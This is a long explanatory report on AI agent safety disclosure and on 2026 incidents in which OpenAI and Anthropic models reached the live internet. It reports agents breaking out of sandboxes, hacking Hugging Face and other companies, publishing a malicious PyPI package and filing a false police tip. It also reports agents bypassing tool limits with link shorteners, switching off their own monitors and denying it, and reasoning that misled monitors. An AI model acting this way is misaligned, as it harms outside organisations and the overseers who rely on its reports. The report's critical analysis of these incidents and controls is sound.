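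Leon Staufer, who led the project, told reporters that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. In an interview in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), he cited the case of Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who said that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to a shared project. Somebody claiming to own the agent said they had only given it general instructions to contribute to such projects. If this anonymous account is true, testing the model in an ordinary chat would probably not have predicted the attack, because a chatbot can't publish to a blog.

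The coding-agent tests that Anthropic funded support Staufer's argument. Prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less than a third as often with OpenAI's automatic reviewer as without it, so the model's score alone would have made the product look much less safe than it was. A model's score can also make a product look safer than it is, if a company gives a well-tested model access that nobody tested.

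Staufer acknowledged that it is very hard to evaluate an agent in the setting where people will use it, and said that only the very big AI companies do so. A small company cannot anticipate every customer's set-up, but it could test its own default settings and publish the results, which would be much cheaper.

Developers describe their agents' features at length, but they have published scores on standard performance tests for only nine of the 30 products. Many companies seem to publish few test results of any kind, so their disclosures about safety and performance differ less than some of the coverage suggested.

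### Browser agents and enterprise products

In February, the news was that browser agents were the most secretive. IBTimes Singapore's *Most AI Agents Skip Safety Reports* said that information was missing for 64% of their safety fields, compared with 63% for enterprise products and 43% for chat. The researchers have since revised these figures, and enterprise products now come out worst:

| Type of product | Safety fields with no information | Share |
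|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (13 products) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser (5 products) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat (12 products) | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The order of the top two groups means very little, because there are so few browser agents that three more empty fields would put them back in first place. The gap between both groups and the chat agents is more reliable. It probably largely reflects who makes them, since the chat group includes most of the products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

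The two groups also differ in what they fail to disclose. A consumer browser agent can go almost anywhere on the web, so its developer has to build in the protections. Eight products, mostly for consumers, limit what the agent's tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. Comet has some of these defences, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of the agent itself, no outside testing and no sandbox.

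Enterprise developers mostly write about compliance. Many of their products have certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company protects information. These matter to a business that hands over customer records, but they don't show whether the agent might delete those records by mistake. The developers of seven of the 13 enterprise products offer safeguards that the customer can set up, but don't describe any sandbox. HubSpot had outsiders try to break into Breeze, but published neither their methods nor their results.

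The best defence of the enterprise approach is that these agents have less access. Breeze works mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which the AI Agent Index calls a natural sandbox. This defence is good for an agent that tidies up sales records, but much weaker when a stranger's email can start the agent with no one watching.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. The company that sells the platform doesn't know everything its customers will connect, and the customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and his colleagues think this leaves nobody clearly responsible for the finished agent.

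Outside China, however, nearly all of these products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so one company often has influence over many of them. In a statement reported in ABC Color's *La mayoría de los bots de IA carecen de información básica publicada* (2026), Staufer warned that a safety problem in one model could affect hundreds of agents, but he also saw an opportunity for evaluation and oversight. A model that resists prompt injection better could help OpenClaw's users as well as the customers of companies that never published a safety test.

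### Has disclosure improved?

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), came out in February 2025 and covered 67 systems available by the end of 2024. Most of the fields have since changed, and only nine are exactly the same, but both editions cover the developer's own safety tests and testing by outsiders.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public information on the developer's own safety tests | 5 of 67 (7.5%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
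| Public information on testing by outsiders | 6 of 67 (9%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

The number of products with published internal results stayed at five, but their share more than doubled because the newer edition covered fewer products. The first edition included 18 academic projects and many products from small companies, and Casper and colleagues noted that most of the formally tested systems came from a few large developers. Dropping the less prominent systems would have raised the percentage even if no company had changed its behaviour. The newer edition was also stricter about outside testing, counting only tests of the agent itself. The figures are compatible with a modest improvement or with none.

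The number of known incidents can't show a trend either, because the first edition did not record them.

### Silence is not proof of negligence

A company may have good safeguards but not disclose them, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or because its lawyers dislike publishing failure rates. The AI Agent Index makes this point about the five products from Chinese companies, only one of which had a published safety framework. Its researchers searched in English and Mandarin but could not see internal documents. Still, customers can't easily tell an undisclosed safeguard from a missing one, so the counts are a fair criticism of the information available to buyers.

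Disclosure doesn't prove that a product is safe, either. Casper and colleagues worried that developers would publish token documents to look good in an index like theirs, so they did not score companies. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but it is also one of the eight products with a known incident: attackers had used it in an espionage campaign. A widely used product from an open company tends to have more incidents on record than an obscure one that nobody has investigated.

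The selection also favours prominent products, whose developers may be more or less open than smaller ones. Replit's agent and Amazon's Nova Act were candidates but are not among the 30.

The data also do not cover the following year's developments. OpenClaw became popular a few weeks after the cutoff and was not a candidate for inclusion. OpenAI has since shut down Atlas, one of the five browser agents in the index. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

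The index covers only public products, so it leaves out the agents that AI companies run internally. Staufer and his colleagues consider those much more opaque. Outsiders usually learn about them only when a company chooses to discuss them or an agent reaches someone else's computer.

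## OpenAI (2026): live internet access removed from frontier training

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, followed a summer in which the company's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of what outsiders know about these internal systems comes from OpenAI.

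### What outsiders knew before 2026

There was little evidence about live internet access during training, and it was mixed. WebGPT had used the live web in 2021, but Anthropic kept Claude offline while teaching it to operate a computer in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that AIs get no internet access in training. That is a fair description of pretraining, in which a model learns from stored text, but a riskier assumption about reinforcement learning, which often requires tools.

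In the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported training gpt-oss, a model with published weights, "in an RL environment with web browsing" to see how much it could help someone create a biological threat. They do not specify in the abstract whether the web pages were live or cached.

In 2025, OpenAI kept its internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, to stop rivals from stealing model weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times. The 2026 rule, by contrast, is mainly meant to protect other people from OpenAI's models.

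After the summer's incidents, OpenAI described the sandboxes used in training and evaluation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), writing, "For some tasks, we disable access to the internet." Other tasks presumably had access. In a post on X reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI later said it had "removed live internet access for all frontier models during training", so at least some of them must have had it. Neither statement shows how much of the training used live access or when the practice began.

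### What went wrong between May and September

OpenAI withdrew access or stopped work several times in 2026:

| System | Access it was meant to have | What OpenAI withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running internal model, around May | Slack, for reporting results, with outside sites blocked | All internal use of the model, until it had new safeguards |
| Internal Model 1, May to July | Software packages from an internal service, and no internet for many tasks | The model itself, and temporarily any frontier research run that could execute code or use internet tools |
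| Latest models intended for release, August | Varied by task | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks |
| Research model in training, September | Stored web pages | The rest of that model's training, and all frontier training until 1 October |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for days. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. In one test, the model looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. But the public benchmark asked participants to submit their results on GitHub, and the model submitted its results there after spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox.

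OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, one of them by a Claude model that another company was evaluating. The leak did little harm and may have helped the other participants, but OpenAI could not take the information back. In the WebGPT debate, Habryka had worried about training AI in a setting with permanent side effects like this one.

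OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned its failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before disclosing this on 20 July.

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, including one it calls Internal Model 1. Agents running on these models exploited flaws in an internal service for downloading software, which let them leave messages for one another and, from 26 May, reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity within days, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

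In June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the models' unintended access to Australian government sites and admitted that the company had responded badly.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Agents that were stuck began searching other companies' systems for solutions. On 11 July they started running code on Hugging Face's servers, and over the following days they obtained some private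 data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

Most of the agents already had the correct answer. They had read a public description of the test and, according to their written reasoning, continued because they believed the scoring would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

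Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not been running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each run before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company's second reason for the pause was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

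On 20 September, a research model got limited internet access during training by exploiting a configuration error, and put questions to a public chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* gives the timing from OpenAI's incident report. The monitor sent its highest-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the human response was slow, and the model carried on for almost two and a half hours before somebody stopped it.

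OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused frontier training for 11 days. In its post on X, the company said the model had found a way outside the "offline world", meaning the stored copy of the web. OpenAI must therefore have introduced the copy before 20 September, so the policy was already at least partly in force when the company explained it in October.

### How a model practises on a stored web

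OpenAI saved a large collection of real web pages and built a search index for them. If a training task asks the model to find a restaurant with vegetarian dishes, for example, the model searches the index and opens a saved copy of a restaurant's menu. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses this method for reinforcement learning on all its frontier models.

Besides pages, the offline world includes a message board, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, and OpenAI says models can also learn to use applications there. For example, a model could practise booking a table on an imitation of a restaurant's website without making an unused booking at a real restaurant.

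This still lets an agent learn most of the skills it needs for browsing, such as writing a good query, comparing sources and finding the right button. Unlike on the live web, every attempt can start from the same pages, so researchers can compare attempts fairly and undo any changes afterwards. OpenAI can also leave out pages that contain the answers to its tests, which would remove one of the incentives that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

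A stored copy of the web is less useful for teaching a model to deal with change. On the live web, someone else may book the last table at a restaurant while the agent is filling in the form. Websites change their layout, break or block visitors that look automated, and people reply to messages in unexpected ways. Researchers can simulate some of this, but only what they think to include. A model trained on old pages might also rely too much on outdated information.

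OpenAI accepts that live access helps to teach browsing, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. Nobody outside the company knows how much skill its models will lose without it. Claude's computer-use training is mildly encouraging, since practice on a few offline programs carried over to other software. Researchers had also tested agents on imitation websites, such as those in WebArena, for years before OpenAI's announcement.

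### The connections that remain

The restriction on live internet access applies to what the model can reach, and some of the systems around it still have outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July attack OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Engineers need these to see whether a run is working, record what happened and check who is giving instructions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now.

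Before announcing the policy, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The agents found vulnerabilities that gave limited internet access in "almost every one" of the remaining services. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, tightened the network restrictions and sent patches to several open-source projects.

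OpenAI concluded overall that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than that no route existed, because it depends on the monitors working. Clubic reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary programming work inside the company. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI said both had interpreted routine instructions as permission.

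### Why not just unplug it?

Members of the public had been asking about this for months. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose job the company had confirmed, complained on X that almost every post brought five to ten comments about unsafe sandboxes or the failure to disconnect the models. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports the engineer's explanation that there is no single sandbox to secure, because training runs need many tools and resources and thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still thought the problem was tractable.

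Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different objection in an interview with Fortune. He said separating the data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. Adler does take the danger seriously. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* identifies him as a co-founder of a non-profit that develops standards for controlling AI.

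Adler's objection applies to physically isolating a data centre, which OpenAI did not do. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, and only the models are confined to the stored web. OpenAI therefore avoided the biggest drawback he described, but it kept some connections that a model might exploit.

The changes were still expensive. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That figure covers only monitoring, and although OpenAI has described the delays and engineering work as costly, it has not given a comparable estimate for removing live access.

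The commenters were right that OpenAI could have acted sooner. A cached web was not a new idea, and OpenAI already used a cached search index by default in its local version of Codex. Hilton had argued in 2022 that heavy restrictions would greatly hinder research. Restrictions did hinder it in 2026, but OpenAI resumed frontier training 11 days after the September incident. The company probably waited mainly because it did not think reducing the risk was worth the expense until its agents had attacked someone else.

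Without better enforcement, a ban on live access in training would have changed little in either the July or the September incident, because the environments involved were already supposed to be isolated. The commenters were therefore wrong to think that disconnecting the models would have been enough. The ban does make enforcement easier, because any traffic from a model to the outside is now a warning sign. When some runs are allowed online, a monitor has to distinguish forbidden requests from legitimate ones.

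Adler's comparison of costs and benefits also leaves out the harm to people outside the company, which he has described himself. He told Transformer that an escape from internal testing was like a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and killing people who were not on board. OpenAI pays for isolation, but Hugging Face and the Australian government had to deal with the break-ins. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. The worry about acting alone was also weaker by late October, because Anthropic had cut live access from its internal evaluations two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

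### Where the rule stops

The rule covers frontier training and most evaluation. OpenAI says that most testing does not need the internet, which leaves room for exceptions, some of which would be reasonable. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately turned on live access in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI explained that this let agents download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement concerned its internal work, so it does not settle what outside evaluators should allow.

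Models also regain internet access as they move towards release. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's employees can connect the models they use to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. Customers' agents still browse live websites and act in users' accounts.

This is less inconsistent than it may seem, because a model in training may not have finished its safety training, and researchers often switch off safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at this stage, and more on the model's own behaviour after release. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding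 software.

That result supports treating the two settings differently, but it does not show that released agents are safe. A lower rate can still produce many incidents if customers run enough sessions, although few customers ask for anything like ExploitGym. Customers also have accounts and private data that a training environment might not contain.

### What would justify restoring access?

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI repeated that frontier training should have no live internet access. According to IANS, the restriction will last until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access. OpenAI bases its decision on the state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI controls only some of these factors, because it cannot repair every website a model might attack. If OpenAI took that condition literally, the ban could last for many years.

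The company has made progress on stopping a model quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that can halt a research run within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system fails, the models stop too. It would have helped in September only if somebody had made the decision promptly. The Insider reports that a monitor can now give the order itself, which should matter more than how quickly the system carries it out.

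OpenAI also wants a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that these cannot yet be as rigorous as the ones used in aviation or nuclear power. The company includes large-scale attacks by its own agents in the evidence. A reasonable case for restoring internet access would show that these attacks kept failing as the attacking models improved, and that models reliably stopped when a task was impossible. The second test is harder to pass by patching software, and it more directly addresses what went wrong in July.

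Outsiders should check that evidence, because OpenAI's delays make it a poor sole judge. In November the company agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreement came as California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state has not proved this in court, but the lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to publish what the assessors find.

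OpenAI could restore live access gradually. It could let a model read a few live websites through a separate computer, with no way to submit forms or run code there, and only for skills that models learn poorly from stored pages. To identify those skills, it could compare models trained on stored pages with earlier models on the same live browsing tasks, after both had finished safety training. If the newer models did just as well, OpenAI would have little reason to reconnect them during training.

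## Anthropic (2026): live internet access removed from internal evaluations

On 9 October 2026, two weeks before OpenAI announced its training rule, Anthropic said it was cutting off live internet access in its internal evaluations, its tests of what its models can do and how they behave. By then Claude had broken into several organisations' systems during security tests and had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. About six weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had made generally available Claude in Chrome, which acts on live websites.

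A model under test can get online because someone left a connection open by mistake, because researchers provided one to make a security test realistic, or because an ordinary task, such as a web search, normally uses the live web. Claude caused trouble in all three situations in 2026, and a better sandbox would have prevented only the trouble from accidental connections.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

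After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model must break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online.

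In four of the runs, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install a Python package that did not exist, and set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get the money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages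 for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 9 September it largely retracted that view, writing that it should not have relied on Claude's statements about its beliefs to make such strong claims about what it actually believed. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more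 likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context.

Anthropic concluded that its models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Even the third model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, but were still willing about 30% of the time.

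The wording of the prompt may have made matters worse. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The statement about access would then be false, and the model would have to guess what else in the prompt is false.

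### Access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's researchers deliberately turned on live internet access for their July security test. They also switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude Mythos 5 from hacking, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* explains. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet but did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no real-world harm. Across several models, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs.

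Nobody had misconfigured anything, and the models were given internet access for realism, which was a fair reason. But they were not permitted to attack whatever was on the internet, and they did not reliably respect that limit.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to keep security tests of its unreleased models offline by default when the usual cyber safeguards are reduced. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. It also wants testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way to do it.

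Other outside researchers still give agents live internet access. In October, agents in a test by Trajectory Labs, the company Anthropic had hired to attack Claude Code's auto mode, caused trouble on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. This single case does not show how common the practice is, but it shows that outside tests can still affect other people's websites after a developer has disconnected its own evaluations from the internet.

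### Ordinary tasks on ordinary websites

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were less serious but more informative about its products. The company had extended its review from security tests to other tests that use real websites, such as those of web search. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the new cases into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

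Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of the cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool to run a calculation when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and discovered a flaw that let it run the calculation on the server.

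The form cases look more like clumsiness. One unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission on another form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. OpenAI's Operator also had to recognise the last step of a task in order to ask users to confirm it.

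The data cases are more debatable. Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, then used them to query the map's server directly. It also searched a database without paying the fee, using a token that a state agency's dashboard gives to any visitor. The agencies had left these tokens where anyone could find them, so the workaround is easy to understand, but they had not necessarily agreed to it. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 once accepted a website's terms for using its data by operating the site's own software.

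Several models, including Opus 5, used free link shorteners when an address was too long for their fetch tool. Anthropic had limited address length to block unwanted behaviour such as injection attacks. A long address can carry private data, so a model that shortens it may bypass this safeguard without any attacker asking it to.

Haiku 4.5 submitted the police tip on 18 July while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Haiku wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact details blank. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

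Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That is probably right, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it. ITmedia reports that the company notified the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

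### Why the rates cannot be compared

The reviews produced very different rates:

| Review | Records examined | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 security test runs | 6 | 1 in about 23,500 (0.004%) |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in about 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 122 runs | 10 | 1 in about 12 (8.2%) |

Anthropic found the seventh run while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In August the company noticed that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses,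 and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

The institute's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate, but this does not mean that deliberate access is 1,900 times as dangerous as accidental access. A model cannot break into a real company from a machine with no connection. For Anthropic's tests, the overall rate is therefore a product:

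share of runs that broke in = share of runs online × share of online runs that broke in

The institute had turned the internet on, so all of its runs were online. Anthropic had selected runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and many of them may have stayed offline. If 1% of the 141,006 runs were online, six break-ins would be about 0.4% of those online runs. If only 0.1% were online, the rate would be about 4%, roughly half the institute's.

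Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action. The institute's runs also included models from more than one developer. Four of the seven runs Anthropic counted were repeats of one exercise, so its total depends partly on how many times it ran that exercise.

The September rate is even less informative. The transcripts included training records, tests unrelated to security, and logs from subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic was right to search all of these, but counting millions of irrelevant transcripts lowers the rate without making any model safer. Anthropic also reported only the severe cases from the search, and it found the false police tip 19 days after publishing the results.

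The institute's 8.2% is useful to someone planning a similar test with the safeguards off. None of the three figures estimates how often Claude misbehaves during an ordinary web search or while filling in a form.

### What Anthropic switched off

Anthropic cut access in stages, first stopping all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. By the end of August it had resumed them with better monitoring and made offline testing the default for such work. It had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review.

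The October rule covers all internal evaluations, not just those of the most advanced models. According to Search Engine Journal, the earlier restriction applied only to some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The rule is easy to confuse with a second measure Anthropic announced at the same time, a set of automatic checks that detect and block the behaviours described in its report. Those checks run during most evaluations and internal agent use of the company's frontier models. The rule's broader scope matters because Haiku 4.5, which sent the police tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a rule for frontier models alone might not have covered it.

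Anthropic has not set an end date for the cut-off, which will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like this. When Anthropic tested its new checks on the reported cases, they blocked every one. The test was necessary but fairly easy, because Anthropic already knew what the checks had to catch.

An earlier result suggests that a harder test is necessary. Anthropic had also built monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but these would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it. Before reconnecting its evaluations to the internet, Anthropic could ask people who did not build the monitors to invent new test cases, including some in which the model's reasoning sounds innocent.

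Public tests of web search, which developers use to compare their models, run on the live internet by default. Anthropic has dropped some public tests and moved others offline, so some of its results may no longer be comparable with other companies'. It has also restricted what Claude can do with tools such as web fetch.

The rule applies to evaluations, so it doesn't by itself cover employees who use Claude for their work. The case of the state agency's dashboard arose from such use. Unlike OpenAI's later rule, it also doesn't cover training, and Anthropic's review included reinforcement learning environments that could reach the internet.

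### Did training reward the workarounds?

Anthropic attributes the behavior to some training environments that had rewarded Claude for getting around restrictions on its tools. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is fixing or removing those environments and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use.

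Training could produce this behavior if the scoring checks only the answer. Suppose a task asks for a fact on a page whose address is too long for the fetch tool. An attempt in which Claude reports that it could not open the page scores nothing, while one that uses a link shortener to find the fact scores full marks. Training then makes the second approach more likely. The WebGPT paper warned of the same mechanism in 2021.

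Anthropic was worried about its training environments before any of these disclosures. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

The company then tested the effects of such flaws in an experiment described in its August post. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. No publicly available model that Anthropic tested in the same security simulations behaved as badly.

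This is good evidence that rewarding workarounds can make a model dangerous, but it does not show how much such rewards contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which would be surprising if the rewards were teaching it directly. Rewarding workarounds seems a more convincing explanation for the link shorteners than for the malicious package.

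### Who checks Anthropic?

Almost everything outsiders know about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which wrote the searches, read the results and decided which cases were serious. It deserves credit for looking, and it might have kept quiet without anyone finding out, since the two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. But people affected by a test should not have to depend on the company's goodwill. Philadelphia's police said they would review Anthropic's report and that the city would explore regulatory protections with state and federal officials.

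METR's investigation is a more immediate check. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement covers the four break-ins, the fourth of which Anthropic found while preparing records for METR. An investigation of the October cases would also need to cover ordinary web tasks, where there is no flag to capture and a harmful action may be a single click on a routine form.

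### Different rules for tests and products

Anthropic's October report announced no change to web access in its customer products. Customers could therefore still have Claude in Chrome submit forms on live websites, often without approving each one, even though Anthropic's evaluators could not.

There are good reasons to treat testing and customer use differently. In security tests, evaluators tell the model to attack something and run it with its safeguards off. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. Evaluators also repeat a task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare failures, so a rare failure is more likely to occur in a test than in a single customer's session.

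Taking products offline would also remove most of their value, while taking evaluations offline mainly makes them less realistic and harder to compare. A test can often use a copy of a website, and nobody needs the result of a practice form. But a customer who wants a table at Lucia's on Thursday needs the restaurant to receive the booking.

But the October cases weaken the argument that the danger is limited to tests. In September Anthropic had said that the misbehaviour in its security incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later it disclosed milder misbehaviour during searches and form-filling, which are ordinary tasks for a browser agent. Some of the models involved, including Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, were already available to customers.

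The safety figures for Claude in Chrome measure only how well it resists hostile pages. Haiku 4.5 wrote to the police without being attacked, and a model that ignored every prompt injection could still press a submit button too early. The product's classifier might catch this if the user had said not to submit anything, but it would have less information to work with if the instructions, like Haiku's, did not mention forms.

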